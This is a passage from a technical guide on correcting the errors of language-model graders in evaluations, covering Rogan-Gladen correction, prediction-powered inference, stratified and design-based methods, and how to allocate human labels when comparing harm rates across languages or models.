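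In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) used a language-model grader to check whether films, toys and local businesses recommended by four models were in a catalogue. The grader judged that between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's film recommendations were not in the catalogue. After correction, three of the four film rates were negative, which is impossible for a true rate.

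Ravikumar attributes the negative corrected rates to having only three labelled films that were missing from the catalogue. But those three labels determine the sensitivity, and a poor estimate of sensitivity can't make a corrected rate negative unless J is negative. The published figures suggest that the grader wrongly rejected one of the 40 labelled films that were in the catalogue. That one mistake gives a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four judged rates, so the correction turns those three negative and is useless at rates this low.

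Software often replaces a negative estimate with zero, as the code published by Lee and colleagues does. The zero means that the error rates don't fit the data, but it looks like a finding that nothing was harmful. This mismatch can be evidence of differential error, even when no responses in the group have been labelled. Suppose an evaluator borrows the English false-alarm rate of 5% for a third language, in which the grader flags only 2% of 1,000 responses. A grader that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses would almost never flag so few, so its specificity must be higher in that language than in English.

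A weak grader makes the corrected gap imprecise. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60 in both languages of the running example, J would be 0.20, and dividing by J squared would multiply the variance by 25. With the same number of responses and labels, the corrected gap would be 10 points plus or minus 53.

Graders this weak occur in practice. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an average J of 0.41 on pairs of chat responses, but only 0.05 on whether code was correct. With a J of 0.05, a one-point error in the judged rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

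Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two models' answers people had preferred. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and each calibration sample had only 40 to 50 labels. The 90% intervals for the corrected win rates were 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average. They were this wide partly because people disagree about which answer they prefer, which makes their votes hard to predict. A grader that looks for clear rule violations should usually have a higher J.

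If a grader flags nothing, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever its error rates are. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated check on an agent that took food and drink orders. The check failed none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so its verdicts carried almost no information about quality.

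Zhang and colleagues also calculated the true rate that a judged rate of 10% would imply for such an insensitive check. With a sensitivity of about 0.2 and a specificity between 0.95 and 1, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%. This is only an illustration because they had not measured the specificity, but it shows how much small differences in specificity can change a weak grader's corrected rate.

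### The case for sharing error rates

Correcting each group separately requires more labels than sharing one calibration. Comparing English with 20 other languages, at 200 labels per language, would take 4,200 labels, while a shared calibration would need only the 200 English ones.

The main statistical argument for reusing labels comes from Lee and colleagues, who show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when the validation sample and the test contain different shares of positive (here, harmful) responses, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. Sensitivity is calculated only from truly harmful responses, so their share of the sample doesn't affect it. Specificity is likewise unaffected because it is calculated only from truly harmless responses.

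They checked this by simulating a test in which half the responses were correct, while varying the share of correct responses in the calibration sample from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate was right on average at every share. The alternatives they tested, including basic prediction-powered inference (which corrects for the grader's average error in the labelled sample), were biased whenever the calibration share differed from the test share. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which favours a different method, concedes that this robustness is an advantage when evaluators can't control which responses have labels.

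This is useful for comparing groups whose true rates of harm differ. If the grader had the same sensitivity and specificity in both languages, an evaluator could use the English error rates to correct both judged rates and get the right gap.

The main question is whether the grader's error rates are the same for both sets of responses. Lee and colleagues consider this realistic because evaluators normally use the same grader and instructions for both. But in the joint tests by AI safety institutes, a single grader with one set of instructions was too lenient in some languages and too strict in others. Lee and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that error rates could vary with the length or style of a response, or with the type of prompt. They suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long responses. This helps if the evaluator knows which features matter and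 has labels for each kind of response.

### What happens when the error rates differ

Fiedler examines what shared calibration does when the grader treats two models differently. When both groups have the same assumed error rates, the false-alarm rates cancel, which leaves:

corrected gap = judged gap / J

So as long as J is positive, shared calibration makes a gap larger without changing its direction. If the grader's errors have reversed the gap, the correction moves it further from the truth. In the earlier example of a reversed gap, the second language was truly 4 points more harmful but appeared 1.4 points less harmful. Correcting both rates with the English figures changes the gap from −1.4 to −1.6 points. Where the true rates were equal and the grader produced a false gap of −4 points, the corrected gap is −4.7 points.

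Fiedler shows that any method that assumes equal error rates across groups has this weakness, not only the Rogan-Gladen formula. Equal error rates shrink every true gap to J times its size, so the method has to divide the observed gap by J to recover the true one. Prediction-powered inference becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator if an evaluator shares its calibration data across groups in the same way.

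Fiedler also derives the size of the error for the group with the borrowed error rates:

error in corrected rate = (difference in sensitivity × true rate − difference in specificity × (1 − true rate)) / J

Each difference is the group's own value minus the borrowed one, and J is calculated for the group that supplied the labels. In the running example, the second language's sensitivity is 0.20 lower than English's and its true rate is 30%, so their product is −0.06. Dividing by English's J of 0.85 gives an error of about −7 points, so the corrected rate is 22.9% instead of 30%. If English's J were 0.30, the same difference in sensitivity would cause an error of −20 points.

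In simulations, Fiedler compared two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. When J was 0.30 for both models, the raw gap was far too small, so some correction was necessary. As one model's J increased, the shared correction became more biased. Once the difference in J reached 0.30, the shared correction was further from the true gap than the raw gap was, and its intervals missed the true value more often. Separate corrections removed most of this bias, but they were often too noisy to be competitive.

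### Biology and mathematics questions

Fiedler then tried the corrections on real data from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The groups were two answering models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the positive label was "correct". Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the reference labels, so the true gap between the models was known.

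The validation sample was a random third of the questions, with about 240 labels per model in biology and 430 in mathematics. The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen 2.5, as if Qwen 2.5 were an older model that people had already checked. Each gap in the table is Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject and grader | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Raw gap | Shared correction | Separate corrections |
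|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −0.2 (−64 to +53) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34 to −12) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−16 to −3) | −3.7 (−18 to +8) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−11 to −1) | −0.8 (−9 to +7) |

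In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both graders made it look much worse. The shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4, and both intervals were entirely on the wrong side of zero. With Mistral Large as the grader, the shared correction estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, but the model had answered 77% of the questions correctly.

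Most of the problem came from differences in sensitivity. Each grader rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers, but less than 3% of Qwen 2.5's. Since both graders rejected the same share, the cause may be how Gemma 3 wrote its explanations. Both graders also accepted roughly half of the wrong answers from either model, which is why J was so low.

Correcting each group separately avoided a confident wrong answer, but the intervals were at least about 100 points wide, so an evaluator would have learned almost nothing about which model was better.

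Correcting a model's measured accuracy with the grader's error rates on that model's own answers did not always give an accurate estimate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the corrected estimate for Qwen 2.5 was 58%, against a true 72%. Given those error rates, the grader should have accepted about 88% of Qwen 2.5's answers in the test, but it accepted 83%. Chance could plausibly explain a difference of that size between two random parts of the data, but the correction divided it by a J of 0.38, which turned 5 points into 14.

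Fiedler also tried a tuned form of prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model. In biology, its estimates of the gap were in the right direction but ranged from 13 to 15 points, compared with a true gap of 4.8 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. In mathematics, all its estimates were within about a point of the true gap.

These are small models, and grading was hard without the answer key. A grader that could reliably solve the questions itself would probably have a much higher J, so errors of 30 points shouldn't be typical. But the shared correction can mislead even when J is moderate. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, yet both shared corrections favoured Qwen 2.5, with intervals that excluded zero.

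A raw gap can also be right by chance. On law questions, the two models answered 33% and 31% correctly, but Mistral Large judged 72% and 70% of their answers correct. Both estimates were about 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled and the raw gap was almost exactly right. The shared correction changed the gap from 2.5 points to 12.6, and the separate corrections changed it to −13.0, though both intervals were wide enough to include the true gap.

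### Checking whether the error rates are equal

Before applying the same error rates to two models, an evaluator can run Fiedler's check on the difference in J between them. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, the evaluator should not use the same error rates for both. If J is low for either model, the evaluator should weaken any claim about the comparison, whichever correction they use.

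The check gave a clear warning in biology, where the differences in J were −0.29 and −0.35 and both intervals excluded zero. In mathematics, the differences were −0.12 and −0.03 and both intervals included zero, so the check gave no clear warning, even though the shared correction produced confident but wrong results with either grader.

Two groups can have the same J but different error rates. If sensitivity is 10 points higher in one group and specificity is 10 points lower, then by Fiedler's formula, correcting that group's rate with the other group's error rates would bias the result by 10 points divided by J.

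Something close to this happened when Mistral Large graded answers to engineering questions. Its specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. The true gap between the two models was 1.2 points, the raw gap was 9.3, and the shared correction gave 20.8, with an interval from 12 to 32. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity did not, so comparing specificity on its own would have caught the problem.

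The same is true of the mathematics questions with Mistral Large. Sensitivity differed by 6 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Specificity was much less certain because only about a quarter of the models' answers were wrong, and that uncertainty carried over into J. Sensitivity also had more effect on the corrected rate because most answers were correct. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and pay most attention to the one that applies to the more common kind of response.

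With small validation samples, a significance test can also miss differences that matter. With 200 labels per language, the 20-point difference in sensitivity in the running example would be statistically significant about three times in four. A 10-point difference would be significant only about three times in ten, but sharing error rates across languages would still lower the second language's corrected rate by 3.5 points.

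The check also requires labels from every group, so evaluators lose much of the reduction in labeling that makes shared calibration attractive. Fiedler accepts this, but argues that once evaluators have shown that a grader's error rates are similar across a particular set of models, they could share those rates in later tests. This is reasonable if the later tests use similar prompts and the models have not changed. It doesn't help with a new language or a new kind of attack, because nobody has yet checked the grader on those responses.

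Ravikumar corrected the judged rates using grader error rates estimated separately for each catalogue but pooled over the four models. For toys, the correction widened the range of rates across models from 49–61% to 44–65%, nearly doubling the gap between the best and worst models. The wider gap is right only if the grader was equally accurate for all four models. Ravikumar had no evidence of this, and drew firm conclusions only about the differences between catalogues.

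## Correcting with the average grader error in a labelled sample

An evaluator can also correct a judged rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the responses in a group, and the evaluator compares the human rate in that sample with the grader's rate on the same responses. The difference estimates how far off the grader is in that group, so the evaluator adds it to the judged rate for the whole group:

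corrected rate = judged rate + average of (reference label − grader label) in the labelled sample

A harmful label counts as 1 and a harmless label as 0. A response adds +1 to the sum if the grader labelled a harmful response harmless, −1 if it labelled a harmless response harmful, and 0 if it was right.

In the running example, the evaluator grades 1,000 responses per language and has people label a separate random sample of 200 from each. A typical English sample contains 40 harmful responses, of which the grader misses 4, and 160 harmless ones, of which it wrongly flags 8. The average correction is (4 − 8) / 200, or −2.0 points, which lowers the judged rate from 22.0% to 20.0%. In the second language, the grader misses 18 of 60 harmful responses and wrongly flags 7 of 140 harmless ones. The average correction is (18 − 7) / 200, or +5.5 points, which raises the judged rate from 24.5% to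 30.0%. The corrected gap between the languages is 10 points, which matches the true gap.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It needs no model of the grader's errors, because a random sample estimates the signed bias directly. If the grader is worse on long or sarcastic responses, the average error includes that effect as long as those responses are about as common in the sample as in the group. Chen and colleagues show that the corrected rate is right on average for any number of labels.

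### A separate average for each group

Correcting both rates by the same average error leaves the gap between them unchanged. The gap stays at 2.5 points whether the evaluator applies the English correction to both languages or pools the two samples and uses their average error of +1.75 points.

This method needs labels from every group, even when the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in all of them, because the signed bias also depends on the share of responses that are harmful.

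The labelled sample also has to match the mix of responses in its group, or the evaluator has to weight it to match. Suppose the grader understates the harmful rate by 2 points on privacy requests and by 12 points on weapons requests, and a group's requests are 90% privacy and 10% weapons. The right correction is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12, or 3 points. If people label equal numbers of each, the unweighted average error is 7 points.

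### The margin of error

The variance of a corrected rate has two parts, one from the graded responses and one from the labelled ones:

variance = judged rate × (1 − judged rate) / graded responses + (disagreement rate − signed bias²) / labelled responses

In English the variance is 0.22 × 0.78 / 1,000 + (0.06 − 0.0004) / 200 = 0.00047, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. In the second language it is 0.245 × 0.755 / 1,000 + (0.125 − 0.003) / 200 = 0.00079, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. The two variances add up to 0.00126, so the gap has a standard error of 3.6 points and a 95% interval of 10 ± 7.0 points.

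The margin of error was ±8.4 with the human labels alone and ±9.2 with the Rogan-Gladen correction. The average-error correction has a narrower margin because people only have to estimate how often the grader is wrong, which takes fewer labels than estimating how often responses are harmful. This advantage disappears if the grader is often wrong. If its sensitivity and specificity are 0.60 in both languages, the margin is ±12.5, and the evaluator would do better to use the human labels alone.

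A tuned version avoids this by giving the grader less weight when it is less informative:

corrected rate = human rate in the labelled sample + weight × (judged rate in the graded responses − judged rate in the labelled sample)

The part in brackets measures whether the labelled sample happened to contain fewer flagged responses than the rest of the group. If it did, it probably contained fewer harmful ones too, so the formula raises the estimate. A weight of 1 gives the basic correction, and a weight of 0 gives the human labels alone. The weight that minimises the variance is:

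weight = (share of flagged responses that are harmful − share of unflagged responses that are harmful) × graded responses / (graded + labelled responses)

In English about 82% of flagged responses and 3% of unflagged ones are harmful, so the weight is 0.79 × 1,000 / 1,200, or 0.66. In the second language it is 0.61. If harm were equally common among flagged and unflagged responses, the weight would be zero.

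The table shows the 95% margin around the 10-point gap, in percentage points, for the running example and for the weak grader.

| Method | Running example | Sensitivity and specificity of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±8.4 | ±8.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±9.2 | ±53 |
| Average error | ±7.0 | ±12.5 |
| Average error, tuned | ±6.1 | ±8.3 |

Another way to express the benefit is to ask how many human labels would give the same precision without a grader. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for this:

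effective labels = labels / (1 − r² × (1 − labels / all responses))

Here r is the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones within the group. In the running example, r² is 0.67 in English and 0.48 in the second language, so 200 human labels give the precision of about 456 in English but only 333 in the second language. To get equal precision, the evaluator would have to label more responses in the language where the grader is worse. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests using a grader only if r² is at least 0.4, and dropping it if r² is below 0.2.

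### How much the tuned version helps in practice

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, the tuned correction is at least as precise as the basic one, and the basic one is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen. They simulated evaluations with 2,000 responses and graders whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. The tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the basic ones. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

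These comparisons assume that people label a random sample of the responses being evaluated. This assumption favours methods that use the share of harmful responses in that sample.

The results were less impressive on real votes from Chatbot Arena. In three of the six comparisons, intervals around the raw judged rate never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. The tuned 90% intervals contained it about as often as they should, and they were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for the basic correction. But each calibration sample had 41 to 49 votes, and the ordinary formula would give an interval 24 to 26 points wide from that many votes alone. So the graders, whose J was at most 0.46, seem to have added no precision.

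The guarantee that tuning never makes the estimate worse holds only in large samples. With 15 to 50 labels, the estimated weight is noisy, and the result can be worse than using human labels alone. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per group. A random sample can also be unrepresentative by chance, which is probably why three of the four tuned intervals missed the true gap in Fiedler's biology test.

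### Correcting with predictive values

The weight in the tuned formula came from the positive predictive value, or precision, which is the share of positive results that are right, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative results that are right.

An evaluator can use predictive values to correct a rate:

corrected rate = judged rate × share of flagged responses that are harmful + (1 − judged rate) × share of unflagged responses that are harmful

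In the English sample, 36 of the 44 flagged responses are harmful (81.8%), as are 4 of the 156 unflagged ones (2.6%). The corrected rate is 22.0% × 0.818 + 78.0% × 0.026, or 20%. In the second language, 42 of the 49 flagged responses are harmful (85.7%), as are 18 of the 151 unflagged ones (11.9%), so the corrected rate is 24.5% × 0.857 + 75.5% × 0.119, or 30%.

Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no labels, the predictive-value correction and the tuned correction are equivalent in large samples. The predictive-value correction is easier to explain. It also shows that the grader's flags are about equally trustworthy in both languages, but that an unflagged response is more than four times as likely to be harmful in the second language.

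Predictive values also have to come from the group they correct. The English predictive values would give the second language a corrected rate of 22.0%, which is lower than its raw judged rate. Even if the grader had the same sensitivity and specificity in the second language as in English, they would give 26.7% instead of 30%, because a flag is more likely to be right where harmful responses are more common.

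### Dividing each group into strata

A grader's errors often vary within a group as well as between groups. In the institutes' test of agents, one grader was mostly too lenient on fraud tasks in Farsi and more often too strict on information leaks. Random samples of Farsi runs still give the right error on average, but any one sample may contain too many fraud tasks and make the grader look more lenient than it is.

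Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, propose dividing the responses into strata beforehand, such as types of task, and labelling a fixed number in each. The evaluator computes a tuned estimate for every stratum and combines them:

corrected rate = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the group × tuned estimate in that stratum)

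Stratifying the sample by task keeps the mix of tasks fixed, so chance cannot distort it. It also lets the formula weight the grader's scores differently in each stratum. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a grader that can reliably check answers about the capital of France but not about the best way to cook a hamburger. The tuned formula would then rely on the grader for factual questions and mostly on human labels for the rest. They also prove that in large samples the stratified estimate of an average is at least as precise as the unstratified one.

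To compare languages, each stratum has to contain only one language. If a stratum of fraud tasks mixed English and Farsi, both would be corrected by the same average error, which can't correct the gap between them. But the number of strata grows quickly. Ten languages with four types of task make 40 strata, so 1,000 labels would leave only 25 for each.

### Known sampling probabilities

People don't always label a plain random sample. An evaluator may want more labels for flagged responses, for example, because harmful ones are rare. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a correction for such cases called design-based supervised learning. They wrote it for social scientists who use language models to label documents. Every response gets an adjusted label:

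adjusted label = predicted label + (reference label − predicted label) / probability of being labelled

The second term applies only to responses that people labelled. For all others, the adjusted label is the prediction. The corrected rate for a group is the average of its adjusted labels.

Suppose people label 100 of the 245 flagged responses in the second language and 100 of the 755 unflagged ones. They will find about 14 false alarms and 12 misses. The unweighted average error is about −1 point, which would move the judged rate in the wrong direction, from 24.5% to about 23%. Each labelled flagged response represents 2.45 responses, and each labelled unflagged one represents 7.55. Weighting by these numbers gives about 35 false alarms and 90 misses among the 1,000 responses, and therefore the correct average error of +5.5 points.

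Adjusted labels are useful only for averages, and individual ones can look absurd. In this example, a miss that people caught has an adjusted label of 7.55, and a false alarm has one of −1.45.

The prediction can be the grader's label. Egami and colleagues instead train a small statistical model on the labelled responses to predict the human label from the grader's label and other information, such as the response's length. They split the data so that no response's own human label influences its prediction. A model that predicts poorly widens the interval but doesn't bias the result in large samples, provided the evaluator knows every response's probability of being labelled and none of these probabilities is zero.

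### Several group variables at once

Safety tests often vary the language, topic and model together, and the mix may differ between groups. In the ten-language test, for example, the Cantonese set had no jailbreaks, so a direct comparison between Cantonese and Japanese partly compares easier prompts with jailbreaks. Correcting every combination separately would soon leave too few labels for each one.

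Egami and colleagues solve this by using the adjusted labels as the outcome in a regression. Ten languages and five topics make 50 combinations, but a regression with one term for each language and each topic estimates only 14 numbers. In a linear regression, the term for Japanese is the gap between Japanese and English among responses on the same topic. If that gap varies by topic, the term is a kind of average of the gaps, and the evaluator can add terms for particular combinations to see the variation.

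Wang and Li (2026) tested such regressions on real data in *Beyond Hard Labels*. One compared rates of hate speech on Twitter and YouTube with those on Reddit, using 300 human-labelled comments out of 2,974. Another compared types of protest event across years and regions, using 450 labels out of 4,271. Three language models supplied the labels to be corrected. The table gives the typical error in the estimated gaps, in percentage points, with a range where the three models differed.

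| Data | Uncorrected labels | Human labels alone | Average error, untuned | Design-based, with a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3.3–5.5 | 5.2 | 5.7–6.3 | 4.8–4.9 |
| Protest events | 3.4–4.0 | 5.2 | 5.2–5.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The untuned correction was worse than human labels alone in all six comparisons, though only slightly for protest events. The design-based version was better than human labels alone in all six.

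The uncorrected labels did surprisingly well. For protest events they had the smallest error of all, because the models' bias was smaller than the noise from having only 450 human labels. This is an argument against always correcting. However, an evaluator needs trusted labels to know that the bias is small, and having people label more events would reduce the noise but not the bias.

Wang and Li also found an easy way to reduce the error, which is to ask the models for probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a comment is hate speech, and use these instead of converting them to yes-or-no labels. This reduced the error in every comparison across their three datasets, by 3% to 21% with the untuned correction and by 1% to 4% with the design-based one. The probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work, since the human labels correct any bias.

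### False findings from uncorrected labels

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the automated labels were 90% accurate, but 95% intervals from a regression on those labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Arawjo ran a much larger set of simulations to test evalstats, a free software package for analysing AI evaluations. Some simulated graders had a constant bias, which cancels when groups are compared, and others had a bias that differed between groups, which does not cancel.

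In the main simulations the groups were truly equal, so a test at the usual 5% level should have produced a false positive 5% of the time. With uncorrected scores, the false positive rate averaged about 15%, even though some of the simulated graders had no bias. With the tuned correction, the rate for each of the nine tests was between 4.4% and 5.3%.

Arawjo also used real graders. Error rates ranged from 57% to 97% for the uncorrected tests and stayed between about 4% and 6% for the corrected ones. The set-up was deliberately harsh, because a different model graded each group. An evaluator who uses one grader throughout should normally expect fewer false findings.

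High agreement with people gave little protection against false findings. For ratings on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on the usual measures, which researchers often describe as almost perfect. A small bias towards one group could explain this. As a grader makes fewer random mistakes, its agreement with people rises, but the bias also becomes easier to detect as a statistically significant difference. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, although in one case with a kappa of 0.81, false findings still occurred about 37% of the time.

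Arawjo took 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics. Six language models then scored the essays, and the average of their scores was 0.15 points too high for one topic and 0.06 too low for another. With 30 human-scored essays per topic, agreement between the models and the raters was 0.66, which most researchers would accept. Yet a standard test on the models' scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.0002).

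After correction, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of essays for people to score, and the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as the human scores alone. The example doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in published work, because Arawjo chose these four topics for how similar their human scores were.

A group-specific bias can also hide a real difference. In a second, artificial example, a new prompt made a system's answers better but shorter, and the grader was biased towards longer answers. Its scores showed no difference between the prompts. A correction based on 15 labelled items per prompt showed the new prompt scoring 1.4 points higher out of 25, close to the true difference of 1.5.

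### Learning corrections from the text

The methods so far correct a group's average but not the grader's individual verdicts, and they work only for groups the evaluator has thought to compare. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes CaLLM, a method that tries to correct individual verdicts for many groups at once, including groups nobody has specified.

CaLLM is for graders that compare two answers and output a probability that people would prefer the first. It relies on multicalibration, which requires these probabilities to be right on average within many overlapping groups of comparisons. When a grader outputs 70%, people should prefer the first answer about 70% of the time, including when that answer is much longer or comes from the grader's own model family.

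To find groups where this fails, CaLLM converts both answers into lists of numbers that represent their content and style. In the main experiments, the grading model also produced these numbers. A learning algorithm then looks through human-labelled comparisons for patterns in the numbers that predict when the grader is overconfident or underconfident, and adjusts its confidence accordingly.

The study tested CaLLM on five datasets, looking at bias by position, length and model family. CaLLM typically reduced the error in the worst-affected group by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best of the other methods reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM also raised the grader's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average.

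Specifying the groups for CaLLM to correct reduced the remaining length error by about a third. An evaluator who plans to compare languages should therefore supply the language of each response, even if the algorithm might be able to infer it from the text.

The method is weakest for rare groups. For a named group, the study's guaranteed limit on the remaining bias is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the group's share of the labelled data, so the limit is about five times higher for a language that makes up 1% of the data than for one that makes up 25%. The method also needs many labels. The two largest datasets each had over 50,000 labelled comparisons. The remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest dataset and 13.4% on the smallest, which had 709 comparisons.

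Someone with only a few hundred labels for a new language is better off correcting the group's average. The two approaches can also be combined. If the evaluator has already used CaLLM to improve the grader with older labels, they can treat CaLLM's output as the grader's label and correct its average error with a fresh random sample from each group. Any bias that remained after CaLLM would show up in that sample.

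### Labels that make the correction fail

All corrections based on average error depend on knowing how the labelled responses were chosen. Suppose reviewers in the second language label only flagged responses. They will find that 14.3% of those are false alarms, but they can't find any misses. Subtracting this unweighted average error from the judged rate of 24.5% would give 10.2%, when the true rate is 30%. Weighting can't fix this, because the unflagged responses had no chance of being labelled.

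Biased choices about which responses to label are harder to spot when nobody recorded them. Reviewers may skip long conversations or pick cases that look suspicious, and afterwards no one can say how likely each response was to be labelled. In Arawjo's simulations of this kind of selection, the corrected test for two independent groups gave false findings only 6% of the time on average across many scenarios, but 21% of the time in the worst one. When the responses to label were chosen at random, the rate in the worst scenario was 10%. For one test that compares three or more conditions, the worst-case rate under unrecorded selection reached 59%.

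Using the same labels to improve the grader causes a similar problem. If an evaluator reads the grader's mistakes on the labelled sample and rewrites the grader's instructions until it stops making them, the average error in that sample will be close to zero. The grader will still make mistakes on the other responses, and the correction will not account for them. Arawjo advises using a separate set of responses to adjust the grader, even if the adjustments are informal.

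The labels also have to come from the population under test. Egami and colleagues exclude cases where the evaluator can't sample from the target documents, and an evaluator who reuses labels from an older model is in that position. Suppose only 10% of the older model's responses in the second language were harmful, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same as now. The grader would have missed harmful responses amounting to 3.0% of all responses and wrongly flagged another 4.5%, for an average error of −1.5 points. Applied to the new model, that correction gives 23.0% instead of 30%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give the right answer, because only the share of harmful responses has changed.

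## Choosing which responses people should label

Every correction for a grader's errors depends on human labels, and people can label only so many responses. Suppose the evaluator in the running example has 1,000 graded responses in each language and can collect 400 human labels. The evaluator could choose responses at random, or choose mostly from one language, from flagged responses or from responses that look suspicious. The best choice depends on what the labels are for. A team that wants to improve the grader should look for its mistakes, and a team that wants one overall rate should take most of its labels from the largest group. An evaluator comparing groups wants the smallest margin of error around the corrected gap.

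### Labels from the test and labels from elsewhere

An internal validation sample comes from the responses whose rates the evaluator will report. An external one comes from other responses, such as a public labelled set or an audit of an older model. A random internal sample can estimate everything in a group's two-by-two table, including the true rate, the signed bias and the predictive values. An external sample can supply only sensitivity and specificity, and only if the grader is as accurate on the responses being reported as on the external ones. If a public set was part of the grader's training data, the grader will look more accurate on it than it is on new responses.

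A few internal labels provide only a weak check on external error rates. Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 on an external set but 0.70 in the second language. A random sample of 50 responses in that language will include about 15 harmful ones, of which the grader will miss four or five. If its sensitivity there were 0.90, it would still miss four or more about 6% of the time.

External labels are safer when used to decide which responses need internal labels. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier pairs of human and model answers to predict which questions in a new survey will need the most human respondents. If the prediction is wrong, the evaluator loses some precision, but the correction still comes from the new labels and stays unbiased.

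### How many labels does a comparison need?

Only harmful responses provide information about sensitivity. If 5% of responses are truly harmful, a random sample of 200 labeled responses will contain about ten harmful ones, though anything from four to 16 would be unsurprising. If the grader catches eight of ten, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, plus or minus about 25 points.

Finding out whether sensitivity differs between two groups therefore takes many labels. Suppose the grader misses 10% of harmful responses in one group and 20% in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of harmful responses needed in each group is:

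(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² = 196

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If people label randomly chosen responses, finding 196 harmful ones takes about 980 labels where the true rate is 20%, about 650 where it is 30%, and about 3,900 where it is 5%. A 10-point difference in false-alarm rates is usually easier to detect because most responses are harmless. For false-alarm rates of 5% and 15%, the same formula gives 137 harmless responses per group, and finding them takes fewer than 200 random labels in either language of the running example.

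An evaluator who only wants to correct the gap between groups doesn't need to know which error rate differs. In the running example, the signed biases differ by 7.5 points, and labeling about 250 randomly chosen responses per language would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With fewer labels, the evaluator can still correct the gap and report a wider margin of error.

### Random samples and the split between groups

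The simplest design is to label a random sample of responses from each group. The labels need no weights within a group and can be used in any of the corrections. The design fails if harmful responses are so rare that the sample contains almost none, or if reviewers skip the responses they find difficult.

The evaluator still has to decide how many labels each group gets. The part of the gap's variance that comes from the labels is:

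a² / labels in the first group + b² / labels in the second group

Here a and b are standard deviations that measure how uncertain the human label remains once the grader's label is known. Moving one label from the first group to the second raises the first term by about a² / (labels in the first group)² and lowers the second by about b² / (labels in the second group)². Moving labels helps until these two changes are equal, which happens when the numbers of labels are in the ratio a to b. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The source of the uncertainty doesn't matter. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) makes this point for surveys, where precision depends on the total of the differences between people, the noise in their answers and the model's errors.

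In English, 81.8% of flagged responses and 2.6% of unflagged ones are harmful. The variance of a yes-or-no label is the share of positives times the share of negatives, so it is 0.149 among flagged responses and 0.025 among unflagged ones. The average variance over all English responses is 0.052, and a is its square root, 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the second language. The best split of 400 labels is therefore about 163 in English and 237 in the second language.

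This improves the margin of error by less than a tenth of a point compared with 200 labels per group. An equal split is nearly as good as the best split unless the grader is far more reliable in one group. If one group's standard deviation is twice the other's, an equal split needs 11% more labels than the best split for the same precision, and it never needs more than twice as many.

Splitting labels in proportion to each group's size can be much worse. If nine tenths of a model's users write in English, a random sample of 400 responses would contain about 360 in English and 40 in the second language. The margin of error on the gap between the groups would be ±10.9 points, which an equal split could match with 112 labels. A group's share of traffic matters when estimating an overall rate, but the gap weights both groups equally.

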